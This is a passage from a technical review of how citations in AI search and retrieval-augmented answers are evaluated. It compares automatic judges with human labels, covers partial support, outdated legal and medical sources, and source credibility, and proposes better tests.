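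F1 also doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept bad citations or reject good ones. About 115 of the 624 citations were good. A judge that wrongly accepts 29 citations and wrongly rejects 29 has an F1 of 0.75, as does one that wrongly accepts 60 and wrongly rejects 10. The first judge's estimate of the share of good citations is correct, at 18%, while the second's is too high, at 26%. If a developer used the second judge as a training reward, the model would get credit for many more bad citations. Leung and colleagues found that judges with similar F1 differed substantially in this way, and they recommend calibrating a judge before training with it.

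Their gold labels may favor language models, however. Six models labeled every citation before a person reviewed their decisions, so an error shared by all six could influence the reviewer, just as GPT-4o's grades could influence the TREC assessors. Two of the eight judges were among these six models. When the six disagreed about factual support, each model matched the reviewer's final label in only 43% to 67% of cases.

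Results from law are mixed. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), on Chinese legal research reports, finds close agreement between an automatic judge and an expert (kappa 0.82). The labels cover whether a source exists, whether it applies and whether the report represents it correctly. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether a legal authority supports the specific proposition it is cited for, and finds that leading models still mistake a match in topic for support. So an automatic judge that can confirm that a case exists and concerns the right subject may still be unreliable on whether the case establishes the point.

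### Partial support and scattered evidence

Even good judges have trouble with partial support. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine automatic metrics with human grades for 12,681 citations from AI search engines, testing how well each metric separated two grades at a time. The table shows the chance, in percent, that a metric scores a random citation with the higher grade above one with the lower grade, so 50 is no better than guessing. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning without testing support.

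| Grades compared | TRUE | BERTScore | GPT-3.5, choosing a grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and none | 92.6 | 91.6 | 57.8 |
| Full and partial | 82.3 | 75.9 | 52.8 |
| Partial and none | 73.9 | 78.7 | 55.5 |

TRUE separated full support from no support well, but did much worse at separating partial support from either. GPT-3.5's poor results are only of historical interest. BERTScore's result in the first row is more important, because BERTScore measures similarity and did nearly as well as an entailment model. Most of the unsupportive citations in this data must have been about something other than the claim, so a judge could score well without checking support.

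Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, built harder examples in the CAQA benchmark. They had ChatGPT write citations from the facts in a database that were needed for each answer, and they deleted or changed some of the facts to create faulty citations. In one example, the answer says that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in "10 Things I Hate About You", but the citation says only that he stars in the film.

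The 25 judges that Hu, Chen and colleagues tested often mistook such partial support for full support. GPT-4 did best among judges not trained on CAQA, but its F1 on partial support was only 0.456, or 0.520 after seeing a few examples. The researchers also split 200 partially supported answers into single facts. People found support for 58% of the facts, GPT-4 for 84% and TRUE for 44%. This fits the pattern in ALCE and the 2024 TREC study, where the entailment model was too strict about partial support and the prompted language model was more lenient than people.

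After training on CAQA, most models scored above 0.9 in every category. But this skill transferred poorly. The trained Vicuna-13B, an open model, scored 0.93 overall on CAQA but only 0.38 on 215 hand-labeled answers from ALCE. It had probably learned to recognize how CAQA's faulty citations were made. A judge's score on the benchmark it was trained on is therefore little help in choosing a judge for another task.

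Some judges also do worse when the evidence is spread over several citations, as it is for the rise in net income. GPT-4's score on CAQA fell from 0.685 for answers with a single citation to 0.451 for those that need a chain of facts, as in the earlier example of the coup in the capital of the DR Congo. But Qwen2.5-14B scored almost the same on both (0.640 and 0.622).

The RAGTIME track avoids the problem by counting a sentence as supported only if each cited document fully supports it alone. Answer A would fail this test because P2 and P3 each give only one of the two figures. The rule makes judging easier but penalizes sentences that correctly cite different documents for different facts.

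### Shared words and numbers

A distractor often contains the same words as the claim, and CAQA shows that this misleads judges. In one example, the answer names the soundtrack of a video game, but the citation names the game's designer. Many judges accepted the citation because both texts mention the game. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, TRUE made a similar mistake on a claim that listed wrist splints, anti-inflammatory drugs and surgery as treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome. It gave a score of 0.52 to a passage about treating the condition without surgery, although the human assessor saw no support for the claim.

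Shared numbers should be at least as misleading, but few studies test them separately. CAQA leaves out arithmetic and reasoning about dates. Hu, Chen and colleagues illustrate the gap with an answer that gives 1990 as the last time England reached the World Cup quarterfinals. According to the citation, England finished fourth in 2018 and reached the semifinals in 1990. The citation contains the year in the answer but contradicts the answer. To detect this, a judge has to infer that a team that finishes fourth has passed the quarterfinals and recognize that 2018 is later than 1990.

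Yuan and colleagues tried to replace their annotations of the MMDocRAG passages with a rule that looks only for matching strings and accepts a passage if it contains the numbers and quoted phrases of the fact. They also asked the two small open models mentioned earlier, which can read images, whether a passage or image states the fact by itself. The table compares these methods with the judgments of two human reviewers on 30 questions. A passage counts as correct only if both reviewers judged that it establishes the fact.

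| Source of labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, following a written protocol | .74 | .87 |
| String matching | .21 | .68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | .78 | .58 |
| InternVL3-8B | .65 | .87 |

Nearly four out of five passages that string matching accepted did not establish the fact. It would wrongly accept P4, for example, because P4 contains both "2025" and "$12 million". It also missed about a third of the valid passages, such as those worded differently. Of the 372 facts, 108 contained no number or quoted phrase to search for.

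Qwen's precision was slightly higher than Claude's, but it missed 42% of the valid passages. InternVL3 found as many valid passages as Claude but accepted more invalid ones. Neither model met the standard Yuan and colleagues had set in advance, which required both precision and recall to be within 0.05 of Claude's. Both had trouble with facts that appear in a picture and again in text. Of the 49 such copies Claude had marked, Qwen missed 24 and InternVL3 missed 13.

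The wording of the question also mattered. Yuan and colleagues asked the models a looser question, whether a passage provides evidence for the reference answer, and calculated precision from the replies. Mean F1 under variant A fell from 0.552 to 0.334 with Qwen and to 0.488 with InternVL3, which implies that the two models rejected many valid citations. The order changed for 14.3% of the pairs of leading systems with Qwen and 13.0% with InternVL3. Variant A had barely changed the ranking with Claude's labels.

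Larger models would probably do better than these two. But Claude is a much stronger model, had a detailed protocol and could search the documents, and about a quarter of the passages it accepted still did not convince both reviewers.

### How good a judge has to be

A judge improves on a gold list only if it makes fewer errors than the list does. On MMDocRAG, 11.4% of the citations that gold scoring rejected were to strict copies. If all the other rejected citations were bad, the list's error rate on the rejected citations was 11.4%. A judge that accepts every copy would then do better only if it accepts fewer than about 13% of the bad citations. A judge with GPT-5 Mini's error rates from the RAGTIME track would misjudge 18.5% of the rejected citations, which is worse than the list.

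If loose copies also count as valid, the list is wrong on 19.1% of the citations, and the two methods are nearly equal. The comparison is rough because it applies error rates from one task to another and ignores citations that support some other statement in the answer. Still, it shows that a judge that is about 80% accurate isn't automatically better than an incomplete list, particularly when most non-gold citations are bad.

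*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that when automatic judges disagree, a majority vote can't show whether the majority is right, because there is still no reference to check it against. Human labels provide that reference only if they are clear. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes an evaluation on 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous labels substantially affected the ranking of fact-checking models.

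A test that could settle how reliable automatic judges are would use citations from real systems, with enough gold passages, copies, partial supporters and distractors to measure the error rate on each type separately. Two people would label every citation without seeing the gold list or any model's label, and a third would resolve their disagreements. About 140 citations of each type would be enough to measure an error rate of 10% to within five percentage points. The four types together would need 560 citations and 1,120 initial judgments, far fewer than the TREC assessors made.

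With such labels, a developer could also correct a judge's scores by solving the earlier equation for the true share of good citations:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{t - f}$$

With the RAGTIME rates, a reported score of 0.75 becomes 0.90. The correction is accurate only to the extent that *t* and *f* are the same for the system being scored. A system that cites many distractors needs its own estimate of *f*, so the labels should cover several systems, with errors reported separately for each.

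## Whether a supporting citation is enough when a better source was available

The income statement (P1) and the chairman's letter (P3) both establish that net income was $12 million in 2025, so even a perfect judge would give them the same score. Someone checking the company's accounts would still want the income statement. Defenders of gold passages can therefore argue that the annotated source is often the right one to cite, and that a support score does not measure this. The argument holds only if the annotators had a reason for their choice and the choice matters to readers.

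### Reasons and accidents

There are good reasons to prefer P1. It has more authority, because auditors examine the financial statements but only read the letter for inconsistencies with them. The chairman's figure also comes from the statement, so a copying mistake could appear in the letter alone.

The letter may be better to cite because it is easier to check. It gives the figure in one sentence, while the statement is a table with several kinds of income. The original may also be outdated. If the company corrects its 2025 figure a year later, the newer report is the better source for what net income was, but the old statement is better for what investors knew at the time. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* describes a similar problem in court. Whether a doctor was negligent can depend on medical knowledge at the time of treatment, so the latest research may be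 the wrong source.

Many gold labels have no such reason behind them. In the earlier example about dirty campaigns, only a chart is labeled gold, although the text beside it gives the same figure, has the same authors and date, and is at least as easy to check.

A simple test could show whether annotators had a reason to choose the gold passage over its copy. People would see the two passages in random order, without labels, and choose the one they would prefer as the citation. If they chose the gold passage about half the time, the annotators' choice was probably arbitrary. Testing a hundred pairs would be enough to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points.

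### How CiteEval rates citations

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) includes the choice of source in a citation's score. In the paper's example, an answer explains inertia and cites a passage that supports the explanation but seems to come from a science fiction film script. The search had also returned a physics textbook and a Wikipedia page. A judge that checked only for support would give the citation full marks. CiteEval gives it 4 out of 5 and recommends replacing the script with the textbook and adding the Wikipedia page.

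A judge can make this comparison only if it sees the passages that the model did not cite. For a statement *s<sub>i</sub>* with citations *C<sub>i</sub>*, the two approaches are

$$r_i^{\text{support}} = \phi(C_i, s_i), \qquad r_i^{\text{CiteEval}} = f(C_i;\, S, R, Q)$$

where *S* is everything the search returned, *R* is the whole answer and *Q* is the question.

Xu, Qi and colleagues collected human ratings in a dataset called CiteBench. Four models from OpenAI and Meta each answered 300 questions, 100 each from ASQA, ELI5 and MS MARCO (a set of Bing queries), with ten passages per question. Three people independently annotated each of the 1,200 answers, at a total cost of $37,800.

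The annotators first decided where each sentence came from. They traced 87.0% of the sentences at least partly to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier sentences in the answer, 3.1% to the model's own knowledge and 0.6% to the question. They rated only sentences in the first group. A model therefore doesn't need a citation for "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories", which follows from figures it has already given. But the rule also seems to exempt a made-up fact with a false citation, because nothing in the passages supports the fact.

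Next, the annotators edited the citations, aiming for the best possible set with as few changes as they could.

| Edit | Reason | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | No change needed | 67.8 |
| Add | Required evidence is missing | 11.3 |
| Add | The evidence is complete, but another source would add credibility | 6.7 |
| Add | A better source should replace a cited one | 1.4 |
| Delete | The citation is irrelevant and may mislead | 6.9 |
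| Delete | Other citations are sufficient | 4.5 |
| Delete | A better source should replace this one | 1.3 |

Finally, they rated the original citations from 1 (no support, or misleading sources) to 5 (full support, with nothing missing or unnecessary). Of these ratings, 62.0% were 5, 16.9% were 4, 8.6% were 3, 2.1% were 2 and 10.3% were 1.

The annotators' edits show that, in this data, a citation that supported its sentence was nearly always good enough. The models wrote the citations that annotators kept or deleted, which make up 80.5% of the table. Annotators wanted to replace only 1.6% of these with a better source (1.3 out of 80.5), and they judged 8.6% misleading.

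The 1.6% may be too low for other settings, because all the ASQA passages come from Wikipedia and so differ little in authority. The figure may also depend on the annotators. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), was 0.980 on where sentences came from and 0.774 on the ratings. Xu, Qi and colleagues do not report agreement on the edits, which are the only direct record of when people wanted a different source.

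### Automatic metrics and human ratings

An automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, has GPT-4o follow the same three steps. It calculates one rating by asking GPT-4o for a number after the edits, and another by regression:

$$r_i = b + \sum_k d_k \frac{n_{ik}}{n_i}$$

Here *n<sub>ik</sub>* is the number of edits of type *k* for sentence *i*, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the total number of edits for that sentence. Xu, Qi and colleagues estimated the weights *d<sub>k</sub>* from the human ratings of 200 answers. Edits that add a source lowered the rating more than edits that delete one. The final score combines the two ratings.

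They then compared several metrics with the human ratings of the other 1,000 answers. The table shows the correlation for single sentences. The middle column covers every sentence that needs a citation, and the last column leaves out sentences without one.

| Metric | All sentences needing citations | Cited sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from ALCE's entailment model | .409 | .227 |
| AttriScore, with GPT-4 Turbo | .459 | .459 |
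| LQAC recall, with GPT-4o | .607 | .329 |
| CiteEval-Auto, with GPT-4o | .731 | .469 |

AttriScore and LQAC are both support metrics that use a prompted language model. AttriScore's results are identical in both columns, perhaps because it scored only cited sentences both times.

CiteEval-Auto has an advantage in this comparison. Its prompts contain the annotators' definitions and rating guidelines, and its regression was trained on the same annotators' ratings. The entailment model outputs only yes or no, so it couldn't match ratings on a five-point scale even if all its judgments of support were correct.

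The higher correlation also doesn't show that source preference matters. Replacements were so rare that most of the variation in ratings must come from missing and misleading citations, which support metrics are also meant to detect. Among cited sentences, CiteEval-Auto's correlation was barely higher than AttriScore's (.469 against .459), although the gap was larger for rank correlation (.441 against .281).

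Whether the metric penalized uncited sentences made a much larger difference. On 3,000 test questions, Llama-3-70b scored highest with the penalty, at 0.909 against 0.898 for GPT-4o. Without it, GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.949 against 0.926 for Llama-3-70b. LongCite-9B, a model trained to write citations, rose from 0.564 to 0.843 when the penalty was removed.

### Whether a second citation helps the reader

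Under CiteEval's guidelines, an annotator can delete a second citation because the first is sufficient, or add a second citation because it makes the claim more credible. The annotators added sources for credibility more often than they removed redundant ones (6.7% against 4.5%), so they evidently didn't regard every extra citation as unnecessary. ALCE's rule is close to their practice, since it allows redundant citations if each supports the whole statement.

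An extra citation takes time to check, and a reader who opens only one may pick the weaker source. The extra citation helps most if its source is independent of the first, since an error in one is then unlikely to appear in the other. P3 is not independent, because the chairman took the figure from the company's accounts.

A redundant source is still useful if the link to the other source stops working. *Verified Misguidance* reports that between 2.1% and 15.5% of the citations from ten AI search systems led to pages that were no longer accessible. One system had cited an excellent source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, but the website had closed months earlier. A second citation to a copy would have let the reader check the claim.

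### Superseded sources in law and medicine

Source choice matters most when a passage supports a claim that is no longer true. *Hallucination-Free (2025)*, a study of commercial legal research tools, gives an example. Lexis+ AI relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court has overturned, but its answer used that decision's description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains that the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* and its "undue burden" standard in 2022, and that courts now apply the rational basis test instead. An evaluator that read only the cited description would probably accept the citation.

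*Hallucination-Free* counts an answer as grounded only if its sources are valid and relevant under the governing law. Under that definition, more than one in six answers from Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI contained a false statement or a false claim of support in 2024 tests, as did a third of those from Westlaw's tool. These totals don't separate errors involving superseded sources from misreadings.

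The problem may have grown as models stopped inventing cases. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity (2026)* reports that legal AI systems that use search now tend to cite real documents that are out of date or lack the necessary legal grounding. Superseded decisions are common enough to turn up in a search. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders (2026)* cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions.

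Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how models respond to outdated sources. They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules in medicine, law, software or online platform policies had changed. For example, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. For questions that a model answered correctly from memory, the researchers gave it a genuine but outdated document.

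The document made 30% of the answers from Llama models wrong and 37% of those from Qwen models. Instructing the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. In a separate test of GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. The study scored answers rather than citations, but a model that repeated the outdated advice and cited the document would receive a full score for support.

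Defenders of support scoring can reply that the judge should take dates into account, since a passage from 2019 can show what the rule was in 2019 but not what it is now. But dates alone may not be enough. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document fixed and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was valid in only some cases. Models adjusted their answers only slightly. When the text included the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right answer in all 50 cases. A support judge would probably need the same information, which an old document can't contain.

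### Secondary sources on the web

Many web sources are a poor type of source for the question, even though most are not superseded. *Verified Misguidance* covers 761,495 citations in answers to questions from 28 online communities. A language model classified each source by type (such as official institution, research or blog) and each question by field. Each combination of type and field has a score from 1 to 5 in a table checked by specialists, so a personal blog scores lower for a medical question than for a cooking question.

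By this measure, 27.1% of the citations went to unsuitable sources, and in 30.6% the answer misrepresented the source. The two problems were largely separate, with 19.8% of all citations failing only on the type of source. A support test would pass most of these despite their unsuitable sources.

Systems that did well on either source type or support often did badly on the other. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. For Claude Haiku, the rates were 30.1% and 12.3%. A developer who used only one of these measures would choose a different model depending on which one it was.

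In an example about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten systems reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while those from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs. Most or all of the blog citations also misrepresented the blogs, so a support judge would have caught them. In a finance example about futures on a stock market volatility index, the average suitability of the sources differed by a factor of two between AI companies.

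These scores rate types of source, so a specialist's careful blog gets the same score as a careless blog. They also don't show whether the search had returned anything better. CiteEval does check this but found few cases where it mattered, perhaps because it used mostly encyclopedia pages and short search results. Nobody has applied CiteEval's method to a large sample of live web answers in medicine or finance, where the two studies would be easiest to reconcile.

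### Two scores instead of one

If source preference matters, a benchmark can score it separately from support. Suppose P1 is the preferred source for the 2025 figure, P2 is the only source for the 2024 figure, and the gold list contains just these two. Gold recall is then a product:

$$\text{gold recall} = (\text{share of facts supported}) \times (\text{share of those that cite the preferred source})$$

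| | Facts supported | Preferred source cited | Gold recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (P2, P3) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B (P2, P4) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer C (P1, P2, P3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Answer A supports both facts but cites the letter for one of them, while Answer B leaves a fact without evidence. Gold recall gives both answers the same score, but the separate columns show a developer which problem to fix.

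Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, scored support and source credibility separately. They asked four chat assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, and split the answers into single facts. They used a language model to judge whether the cited pages supported each fact, and a database of media ratings to determine whether those pages were credible.

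| Assistant | Supported by any cited source (%) | By a credible source (%) | By a non-credible source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 77.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 75.5 | 1.4 |
| Perplexity | 86.0 | 81.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1 | 71.6 | 1.0 |

GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4o on support but below it on support from credible sources, although the confidence intervals for the second measure overlap. Most of the gap between the first two columns comes from websites without a rating. On local topics, Perplexity's score fell from 81.2% to 66.8% when only credible sources counted, even though none of its facts relied on a source rated non-credible. A list of credible publishers therefore has the same weakness as a list of gold passages, since both penalize good sources that nobody has listed.

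Rating the page itself avoids such a list. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 3,996 web pages on eight criteria, including authority, freshness and whether advertising interferes with reading. GPT-5 came first overall. The search tool that came third, made by a company where one of the researchers works, had very relevant sources but lower scores for authority. The automatic scores for freshness were the least reliable, differing from human scores by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale, so freshness is a weak substitute for knowing whether a document still applies.

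Superseded sources need a stricter rule than a lower rating. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) proposes one for search results, under which a set of results passes only if it leads to the correct answer and includes, for every superseded document, a later one that replaces it. If the rule were applied to citations, an answer could discuss *Casey* only if it also cited the decision that overruled it. For Supreme Court cases, an ordinary search by meaning passed 17.2% of the time, and a method that also looked for later decisions passed 92.6%. The rule requires a record of which documents replace others, and many collections don't have one.

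A developer can't tell from separate scores how much support to give up for a better source. In law, citing an overruled case should probably count as a failure, however well the case supports the sentence. For the net income figure, citing the letter is at most a small fault, and penalizing it as heavily as citing P4 would be hard to justify.

### Whether readers catch more errors

How serious that fault is depends on what readers do with citations, which none of these scores measures. Xu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings still need testing against users' trust and experience of checking answers.

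An experiment could give readers answers with planted errors and ask them to check the citations. Some readers would get the original source for each claim, some a secondary source and some both. The researchers would record how many errors each group found and how long the checking took. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors found, they would need about 350 checked errors per group, and more if each reader checked several errors.

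Which source better helps readers catch errors should depend on the type of error. If the chairman's letter misstates net income and the model repeats the mistake, only a reader who sees the income statement can discover it. If the model misreads a correct figure, a reader can catch the error with either source, and the letter may be faster to check. *AI-Voyager (2026)* cites earlier research in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on AI mainly when they made checking easier. If the same holds for citations, a clear secondary source could protect readers better than an authoritative one that few of them can follow.
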